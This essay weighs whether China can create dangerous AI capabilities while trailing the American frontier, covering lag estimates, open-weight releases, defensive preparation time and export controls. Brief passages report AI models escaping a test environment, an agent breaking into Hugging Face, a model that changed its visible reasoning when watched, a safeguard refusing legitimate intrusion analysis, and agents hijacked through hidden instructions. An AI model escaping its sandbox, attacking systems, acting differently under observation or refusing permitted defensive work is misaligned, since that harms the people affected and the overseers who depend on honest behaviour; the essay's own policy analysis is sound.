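# Whether China can produce dangerous AI capabilities without leading the frontier

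## What leading, following and dangerous capability mean

The most capable AI models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like them, Chinese companies build large language models, which produce text and computer code and can, with suitable software around them, work through long tasks alone. Chinese models have tended to reach each new level of ability some months after American ones. Estimates of the delay in late 2026 ranged from about three to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The US government tries to keep the delay long, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

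Suppose an American model can break into a company's network without human help today, and a Chinese model will be able to do the same in six months. The American lead then seems to postpone the dangers without removing any. A criminal who can't get past the American developer's controls has to wait six months for such a tool, and a hospital with a badly protected network has six months to repair it. A Chinese intelligence service gets the tool six months later than it would have if the Chinese model had kept pace. How much the delay helps depends on what people do with it. It could help a great deal if the hospital repairs its network, but it could also make no difference.

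### Frontier, lag and preparation time

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, including models that their developers have not put on general sale. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A comparison of products that anyone can buy would leave out this model, one of the strongest American systems. Alex Stamos, a former security leader at Facebook, called it "quite possible" in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers also privately hold very good models. Outsiders cannot test secret models, so any measured frontier covers only the models they can reach.

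The leader is the developer or country whose model first has a given ability, and a follower gets there later. The lag is the time between the two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, shows how testers arrive at a figure. They take a model from the follower, look for the leader's model with about the same scores, and count the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February on 70 short hacking exercises. That makes four months. AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry an attack from first access through to the end, and there GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, which makes nearly seven. One Chinese model thus has two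 lags in a single field, depending on the length of the task. (AISI trusts the second figure less, because it rests on fewer tests.)

For safety, the lag matters mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare for a new ability before it becomes available without safeguards. Both the lag and the time needed to prepare a defence are counted from the day the leader's model first has the ability. If the defence takes no longer than the lag, it is in place by the time the follower has the ability. If it takes longer, defenders are exposed for the difference. With a lag of six months, a four-month software fix is ready in time, but a 24-month programme to replace old hospital equipment leaves 18 months of exposure.

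This calculation is crude. Defenders can start only when they learn of the capability or get access to the leader's model, which may be well after the leader has developed the capability. If a follower tightly controls its own model, defenders have longer than *L*. For some dangers, nobody can estimate *D* because nobody knows what an adequate defence would be.

### Dangerous capabilities, and two ways to measure them

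A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as carry out a network attack unaided or guide someone through work on a pathogen. "Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, but a workable definition is mass death or the lasting failure of services on which a whole country depends. Catastrophic risk is the chance of either. An attack that shut down hospitals and electricity across a country in winter might qualify, while the theft of one company's customer records would fall well short.

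The capability threshold is the level of an ability at which a given kind of serious harm becomes practical. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, described something like this in November 2026 when he predicted that the cyber ability of models and soon their biological ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", in remarks quoted by Ding and Anderson. The threshold depends on the user and the defences as well as the model. A system that only speeds up an expert's work may be enough for a military hacking unit but useless to a teenager. Better defences raise the threshold because a well-protected network takes more skill to attack.

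A threshold is an absolute measure of what a system can do, while a lag or a ranking compares it with other systems. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues for absolute measures. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not a better American system exists, and that policymakers who rely on rankings become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

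His own example is CyBench, a set of security puzzles on which he marks three approximate levels: basic exploitation, multi-step attack chains, and complex operations without a human. The 2025 Chinese models he discusses could manage ordinary security testing but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same year, could do some of a mid-level operator's work alone. These levels are more useful than a ranking, which would show only that the American model was ahead, because a defender can use them to work out what sort of attack to expect from somebody who has the weaker model.

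Still, the relative measure is the right one for some dangers. If two armies both plan with AI, or attackers and defenders both search the same software for flaws, the side with the better model has an advantage however capable the two models are. Absolute measurements are also hard to get. Remler himself uses American systems as reference points because there are few independent tests of Chinese ones.

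### Open models, closed models and agents

How much a follower's arrival matters depends heavily on whether its model is closed or open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and gives users access through a website or a programming interface (an API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on private machines and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the term is loose, because developers do not usually publish the training data or code.

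Whether a model's weights are public affects which safeguards against misuse its developer can use. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use and ban users. Most of these measures require control over access, which the developer permanently loses once the weights are public.

Either kind of model can become an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, when someone connects it to tools. The connecting software is called a harness. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software, which gives a model access to files or lets it run code. A test of the model alone can therefore miss what a user can do with a good harness, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can improve the harness later.

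### The Chinese developers

Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are technology giants with businesses in online shopping, social media and messaging. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and presents itself as a pure research laboratory. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, both grew out of Tsinghua University. MiniMax, like Z.ai, is listed in Hong Kong. A Stanford analysis, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, names more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish strong models, including Baidu and Huawei.

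Chinese developers became known abroad for open-weight models, and several still release them. Moonshot released the weights of its flagship model in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews. MiniMax launched its M4 model on 3 December through its own services and plans to release the weights within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

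Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to release the weights of its top models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was its first major model without open weights (Jordamøn 2026, *The open-source runway*). In August 2026 the company promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model at the time (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights but promised smaller open versions. Alibaba also removed training data that would have strengthened the model's attack skills (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Tencent and Moonshot likewise reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their autumn models before release. ByteDance appears on the Stanford list of open publishers, but its Seedance 2.0 video model is proprietary.

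It would be a mistake to read every closed release as caution. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from the spring of 2026, explained that season's closures by the need to earn money, and that need has not gone away. DeepSeek's new policy is more plainly about safety. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

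- It can release the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model.
- A model that matches or beats that reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- A model at the global frontier stays closed unless DeepSeek has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines".

The red lines are absolute, but the tiers are relative to a reference that rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger open model. DeepSeek can then release more without the extra analysis, which is a little uncomfortable.

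### Why the question became pressing

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Its quality surprised people outside China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have speculated since then that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but the open releases have continued. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness as well as security and control in a July 2026 speech. R1 made it hard to dismiss China, the follower, as a maker of poor copies, but it did not make China dangerous in the catastrophic sense, since even frontier models had not obviously reached that point.

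In April 2026, two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. GLM-5.2 came out at about the same time, free to download, and drew praise in Silicon Valley for its work as an agent. For a developer that trails the frontier and gives its models away, catching up would now mean releasing much more dangerous cyber capabilities. It is uncertain whether this will happen at the usual pace. AISI cautions that its measured lags, based on comparisons with models up to February 2026, do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the April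 jump.

### How a follower can cause harm

The follower's own government may use the model. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and Remler cites procurement records that suggest the Chinese military is increasingly adopting Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. The lag matters more to an army at war, whose opponent may have a better model, than to an agency surveilling its own citizens, which only needs a model good enough for the task.

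Other people may use the model after release, with or without Beijing's approval. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is misuse, which means deliberately using a model to cause harm. The calculation of preparation time applies best to this kind of harm.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not then attack other organisations' websites, as American models had done that summer. Remler mostly leaves this danger aside because Chinese systems share it with all others. But it belongs in any account of what a follower can do, because a developer in second place can lose control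 of a model too, and the leader's better model does not prevent that.

Insecure systems can also lead to harm. Someone may steal a model's weights from a poorly guarded laboratory, or hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. Hijacking an agent harms the people who rely on it, and a weaker model with many users may expose more people to this harm than a stronger model with few.

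Finally, a follower may cause harm just by being close behind the leader. If the leader's developers or government believe that a competitor is six months behind, they may shorten tests or release a model they would otherwise have held back, and any resulting accident would involve an American system. In June 2026, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models, Stamos told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for "cutting each other off". His remark is an example of this pressure, but it does not prove that anyone has shortened testing as a result. Unlike the other routes to harm, this one depends on what the leader believes about the gap, so even a mistaken estimate of the lag could cause it.

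## The view that being close behind is enough

Some of these harms require only that a model reach a certain level of ability. A model that can take over a badly protected hospital network can do so whether it is the best model in the world or the fifth best. People who think that being close behind is enough therefore argue that Chinese developers only need to keep improving to produce something catastrophic, even if they never overtake or even match American developers.

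### The argument step by step

The argument starts with harms that require a fixed level of capability. One of AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It does not become harder when American models improve, so a Chinese model that could complete all 32 steps against a real network of the same kind would threaten that network even if American models were better.

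A follower that keeps improving will eventually pass any fixed level of capability, even if it improves more slowly than the leader. If Chinese models improved at half the American rate, they would fall further behind every year but still reach that level. Remler, who puts the lag at 3 to 12 months over the two years before his June 2026 report, warns that his findings will date quickly because Chinese models keep improving. A Chinese system that could not run a network attack alone early in the year might be able to by the end. This step of the argument fails only if Chinese progress stops or levels off below the dangerous level. It is much harder to predict when Chinese models will reach that level than whether they will.

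The argument's last step is that a better model elsewhere does not by itself undo the harm. In *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, Adler (2025), a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gives the extreme example of a Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command and control a small percentage of the time. This would be a serious problem even if an American system could disrupt the Chinese equivalent more reliably. The American system might deter Beijing from trying, but it would not deter a criminal gang or prevent an accident. Somebody could use the better model to find and repair the weaknesses first, but the protection would then come from the repairs rather than the lead itself.

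Remler writes that a wider gap would reduce some risks but eliminate none, and would have no practical effect on others. His clearest example of no effect is surveillance. He says the same of biological weapons, where the evidence is thinner. On cyberattacks, he adds that an attacker often has to chain several software flaws together, and AI help with any one of them makes the whole attack easier. A model can therefore matter even if it is far from able to run the attack alone.

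Remler complains that rankings breed complacency and defeatism, and he proposes that officials stop asking whether the United States is winning. They would instead ask, for example, whether a given measure would help keep Chinese AI from becoming able to sustain certain kinds of autonomous attack by 2028. A government can tell whether it has met a target like that. Remler still wants to delay China's progress. He favours tighter export controls and thinks "as large of a lead as possible" is a better goal than winning a race, but he doesn't think the size of the lead shows whether anyone is safe.

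### Who holds the view

Remler is hostile to Beijing. He thinks the most significant risks come from Communist Party rule, and he calls the case for cooperating on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of the party's use of AI safety as a tool of state power. But the three steps don't depend on these views, and people who want to talk to Beijing start from the same premise.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), written on the eve of the two presidents' May summit, said that Chinese models would probably soon match Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 and pose comparable risks. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can be misused to cause a catastrophe anywhere. A month earlier, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) had called for the two countries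 to work together on such risks. Knight and Singer point out that the person who engineers a pathogen or attacks a power grid might live in China, the United States or India. They want the two governments to discuss how to test models for such dangers without sharing the specific methods that make a model misbehave.

This position is compatible with a firm line on China. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and he recalls that the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, his colleague Sheehan (2026) thinks engagement can work without trust, because each country has its own reasons to build AI safely. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable,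 he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Someone who cared only about the lead would refuse to share the technique, but Sheehan would accept the small gain in Chinese capability because an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans too.

Remler and the Carnegie writers therefore disagree mainly about the remedy, specifically whether talks would make Chinese models safer or merely give Beijing something to bargain with. The argument about thresholds can't settle that, but it does imply that Americans have a direct interest in the quality of Chinese safeguards, however their government tries to improve them.

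Earlier versions of the idea were more about advantage than catastrophe. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) told senators that China "doesn't need to be at the cutting edge to win". They meant that a rapid follower could profit by finding more uses for other people's advances, though they still thought it dangerous to let China get there first. By June 2026 followers had themselves become a security concern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials attributed some of the urgency of that month's Five Eyes warning to the fast rise of cheaper Chinese and Japanese models.

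### When the length of the lag matters

A small model, purely an illustration with invented numbers, shows when the lag makes a difference. The leader's AI crosses a dangerous threshold at time 0 under its developer's control, the follower's crosses it *L* months later without safeguards, and defences are ready after *D* months. The unprotected period *U* is then

*U* = max(0, *D* − *L*),

which means *D* minus *L*, or zero if the defences are ready first.

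The table shows what happens to three different defences if a lag of six months halves.

| Time needed for the defence (*D*) | Unprotected period if *L* = 6 months | Unprotected period if *L* = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 5 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |

The three-month defence is still ready in time, though only just. The 24-month one leaves 21 months of exposure instead of 18, which is a sixth more. The middle row changes in kind, because a defence that used to be ready in time now comes two months late. The length of the lag matters most for defences that take about as long as the lag itself. AISI found that the lag of open-weight models in cyber ability had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. This hurts a company whose repairs take half a year, but makes little difference to a hospital that needs five years to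 replace its equipment.

The view is therefore strongest where defences take a long time to build. To remove those 18 months of exposure by holding China back, the United States would have to extend the lag from six months to 24. A modest lag can protect people completely if defences are quick to build, as long as somebody uses the time to build them.

Dangerous levels of capability may also come one after another. Suppose the leader reaches a new one every six months, and defenders then need 24 months to prepare a separate defence against it. Once this pattern has run for a while, a follower six months behind will always have three dangerous capabilities for which the defences are not ready, because it gains a new one each time defenders finish preparing for an earlier one.

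Real values of *L* are hard to obtain. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that people often confuse: how long ago the frontier was where the Chinese model is now, and how long the Chinese model will take to reach today's frontier. Testers such as AISI can answer the first, but the *L* in the formula is the answer to the second, which nobody can measure in advance. The two answers may differ greatly after a sudden jump at the frontier, such as the one in April 2026.

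It is also unclear what a leader would do with its lead. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) asks this of people who want the United States to race for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that equals people at most mental work. If America got it a year or two before China, it could hack or bomb the Chinese programmes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern compares this with the atomic bomb, which made other countries, above all the Soviet Union, want their own. A leader that is unwilling to stop the follower by force or agreement has to prepare for it to catch up, which people who argue for racing often leave out.

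### Thresholds depend on defences

One objection is that no threshold is absolute, because the ability an attacker needs depends on the target's defences. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes every step there might still fail against a bank whose security staff notice it partway through. The puzzles on which Remler bases his cyber levels have no active defenders either, and he admits that existing tests do not fully support the approach he wants.

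People who think being close behind is enough can concede that the threshold for dangerous capability moves. It moves as defences change, and the ranking of the models has no effect on its own. Whether a Chinese model can break into a hospital depends on the model's abilities and the hospital's defences. A better American model changes the result only if the hospital or its software suppliers use it.

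Defences also vary from place to place. Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals repair their networks within six months and the other 20 take two years. By the time a follower six months behind gains the same capability, most of the hospitals are protected, but 20 remain open to attack for another 18 months, and criminals can look for them. A higher average standard of defence does little to protect those 20, because attackers who can choose their victims only need to be able to breach the weakest target worth attacking.

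I think this reply succeeds on the principle and leaves a practical difficulty, since someone has to test Chinese models against realistic defences.

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, and wants the national laboratories to run classified attacks on these models. Public testing has improved since he wrote. He complained that AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model, but the following month AISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

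### What a second model adds

If the leader's model is already on sale, a criminal can use that one, so the follower's seems to add little. Remler's own report contains some evidence for this objection. Anthropic caught a group, probably Chinese, using its model for an almost fully automated cyber campaign. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Remler notes that open-weight alternatives existed when people used OpenAI's model for such operations. These users chose OpenAI's model largely because it was free and easy to use.

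But both companies found out and could cut the users off, which nobody can do with a copy that runs on an attacker's own machines. AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible. Open-weight models may also be cheaper to misuse. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The strongest models are also not always on sale, and an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would give everyone an ability that Anthropic has reserved for selected organisations.

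Attacks can sometimes be detected even when the model behind them can't be controlled. The Australian security company CyberCX identified a researcher at Zhipu who was using AI to run thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. Remler thinks the case suggests that monitoring the platforms can still expose such operations, though he doubts this would work well on a large scale.

Open models can also help defenders. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to do the analysis. In the formula, an open follower ends the preparation time but may also shorten *D* for some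 defenders.

The objection does hold for two equally capable open-weight models, since the second gives attackers little they don't already have. For misuse, then, *L* should end when the first capable copy that nobody controls appears. It might be a Chinese release, but it could equally be an American one or a stolen copy of a closed American model.

### Whether the argument is about China

The argument about open-weight models applies to any developer that releases them, not only to Chinese ones. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper discuss DeepSeek and Kimi together with two American open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Just Security goes further and treats the claim that Chinese open models are too risky while American ones are fine as a smokescreen for protectionism. It proposes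 testing every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, wherever it comes from, and admitting those that pass to the American market.

The objection is right about misuse by people outside the Chinese state. A criminal gang gets the same help from the same weights no matter who published them. Remler himself accepts that some risks come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards.

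The argument singles out China because Chinese companies currently lead in open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model when AISI did its tests. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for frontend coding, the programming of what users see on a website. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), and Moonshot published its weights eleven days after the launch. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, with no guarantee that it would continue. If a French or American company took the lead, the argument would apply to that company instead.

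Washington also has less power over a Chinese developer. It can require an American company to test a model before releasing it anywhere, but it can only keep an untested Chinese model off the American market. That would protect American customers from a bad product but wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from downloading it. Even a national ban on a platform has limited effect. Loke and Casper observe that Chinese companies produced 41 per cent of the models that people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. The two favour standards that both countries share, partly because researchers anywhere can inspect open weights and neither government would have to trust the other's claims.

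Remler's concerns about the Chinese state are more specific to China, though not entirely, since the Chinese army can also download American open-weight models. But only a Chinese developer must by law help Beijing's intelligence services, and it may hold foreign users' data and stronger models it has not released.

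## The view that a lead still protects

Others think the American lead still offers protection. One argument is that a head start gives defenders time to fix whatever a new capability threatens. Another is that Chinese developers rely on the United States for chips, model outputs and published methods, so the United States could widen its lead, or slow its own development without losing first place.

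### A head start for defenders

People usually call this head start the "adaptation buffer", a term from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, means the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but the attackers can't do it yet. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had urged a similar strategy in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that of reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread.

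Toner thinks people who want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely have misread how costs change. Building the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A level of performance that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming laptop a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium in a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She expects permanent controls on AI to become more invasive and less effective each year in the same way.

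So Toner would use the delay to strengthen defenses while there is still time. Governments would teach the operators of power grids and similar services what AI-driven cyberattacks to expect, help them rework their security, and plan for recovery after a large attack. Companies would build the abilities of the newest models into widely used defensive software before attackers get models of the same strength. Against biological weapons, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks. Most of these measures don't require AI. Toner says that she isn't an expert in either field and that these are only sketches.

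Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping frontier models private for a time, or testers can forecast the ability earlier so that defenders start sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

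The hardest objection to answer is that the buffer may be too short for the defences that matter most. A broad-spectrum antiviral takes years to develop, but Chinese models trail the frontier by only months. Toner concedes much of this. She doesn't like the odds if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Still, a half-finished programme does some good, since a city that has stockpiled masks for its nurses is better off than one with none, even if the new drugs are years away.

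A head start also helps only if people use it. In June 2026 Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. Restricting access lengthens the head start but can also hinder defenders. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see how abilities such as finding software flaws are developing. He feared that tighter limits on access to American systems would make it harder for defenders to anticipate what comes next.

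### Dangers that nobody has forecast

Another argument for the lead is that dangers nobody has foreseen tend to appear first in the most capable models, so it matters who builds those models and how carefully they test them. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and chains them together by itself.

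There is some evidence that American companies test more. Toner credits the leading ones with running uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people who are trying to make a biological weapon. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. (A laboratory can test without publishing, so this count probably understates what they do.)

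But the most careful testing available may not be good enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the people who tested OpenAI's Astra found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Discovering a danger early protects people only if the developer acts on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

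The claim also has exceptions. If a new technique makes an old open-weight model dangerous, as Toner fears, the danger may first appear on an unknown user's computer.

### How a follower depends on the leader

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. They train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. They also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training materials after prices have fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

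The estimate matters for predicting what an American slowdown would do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get out of the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage, which would shrink if the supply did. Toner's objection to permanent controls doesn't apply here, because she regards chip controls as useless for stopping somebody with eight processors in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may need.

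### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's May 2026 essay describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI systems that could transform the economy and the military balance.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match a major American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Security staff in the United States and allied countries have used the better models to fix vulnerabilities in their networks. In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's companies and armed forces put them to use faster. Chinese military hackers have broken into more American infrastructure, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across much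 of the world.

The second version looks a lot like late 2026, with a similar lag. Anthropic warns in its summary that China might overtake America, but in the scenario China does its damage while still behind, as people who think being close behind is enough would predict. Anthropic's answer is to widen the lead. The two-year hospital programme would just fit within a 24-month lead, but not a 12-month one.

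Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, accuses some of them of copying its models, and recommends that the government help export American AI. It has also given up some business for its position. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the company had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China and other restricted regions. Anthropic is not the only source for the claim that limited access to chips holds China back. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank that doesn't sell AI models, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and a shortage of capital were limiting Chinese laboratories.

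### The same dependence as a reason to slow down

In December 2026 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, published an essay that draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Its presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months, and she wants developers to make today's systems safe before they build stronger ones. The standard reply is that America can't slow down because China won't. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put America's lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Rodriguez answers that China is keeping up only with American help, so if America is serious about its lead, it should start by withdrawing that help.

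She finds it telling that some of the loudest advocates of racing, including Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, have wanted to sell China more chips. This is a fair complaint about the two men, but it doesn't show that the race argument is wrong, since one can believe in the race and oppose the sales, as Anthropic does.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce the American lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which would turn a tenfold advantage in computing power into one of about 9.8. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, but even a large cut might set a company back only modestly, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If each step took ten times as much, for illustration, a company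 that gave up half its computing power would fall back by about a third of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

However, the argument from dependence supports a slowdown of some months but not an indefinite stop. If Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind without American help, and could keep up their own pace, a pause much longer than that would let them take the lead.

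### When the two arguments conflict

Amodei linked the two arguments in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe, though he added that the plan might be futile. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly and use the time gained wisely. He still wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

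A leading country can't always use the same months of its lead both to slow down and to prepare defenses. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous ability in January 2027 and the follower in January 2028. If defenders can't begin until the leader's model exists, they have 12 months. Now suppose the leader slows down and reaches it in July 2027. A follower that does all its own work still arrives in January 2028, which leaves defenders only six months. A follower that can only copy arrives in July 2028, so defenders keep all 12. Chinese developers are somewhere between these two cases.

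This gives people who rely on the buffer a reason to press ahead, because the sooner the leader has the ability, the sooner defenders can work with it. But that reason weakens the more the follower depends on the leader, since a faster leader then speeds up the follower too and brings the danger forward for everyone. It also weakens if defenders can start from a forecast. The slowdown doesn't bring the follower's arrival forward in either version of the example, so those defenders would lose no time, only six months' use of the leader's model.

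Delaying public release fits both arguments better than pressing ahead or halting research. While a developer holds a model back, it can share the model with defenders, and Chinese developers have nothing new to distil. ChinaTalk reckons that if American companies held their models for an extra six months, China would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the two countries' relative position might hardly change. But capabilities inside the laboratories would keep growing at full speed, so a delay would do little to address fears of an accident there.

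### Whether anyone can close the channels

All of this assumes that the United States can cut off what China takes from it, and trying to do so carries risks. According to NDTV, the US administration doesn't want to provoke Beijing into restricting the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones, and it has held back from sanctions over distillation. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres in South-East Asian countries that Trump's tariffs have alienated.

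A deeper objection is that the dependence may be partly a choice. Following is cheap, so a follower has little reason to do more. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, says that some Chinese work is indistinguishable from original innovation and that Beijing has an extraordinary record of redirecting money once it sees a strategic opportunity. It also argues that a real breakthrough is unlikely to stay secret for years. Estimates of how far China would fall behind without American help are based on developers who have that help, so they don't show how the same developers would behave if they lost it and had state backing.

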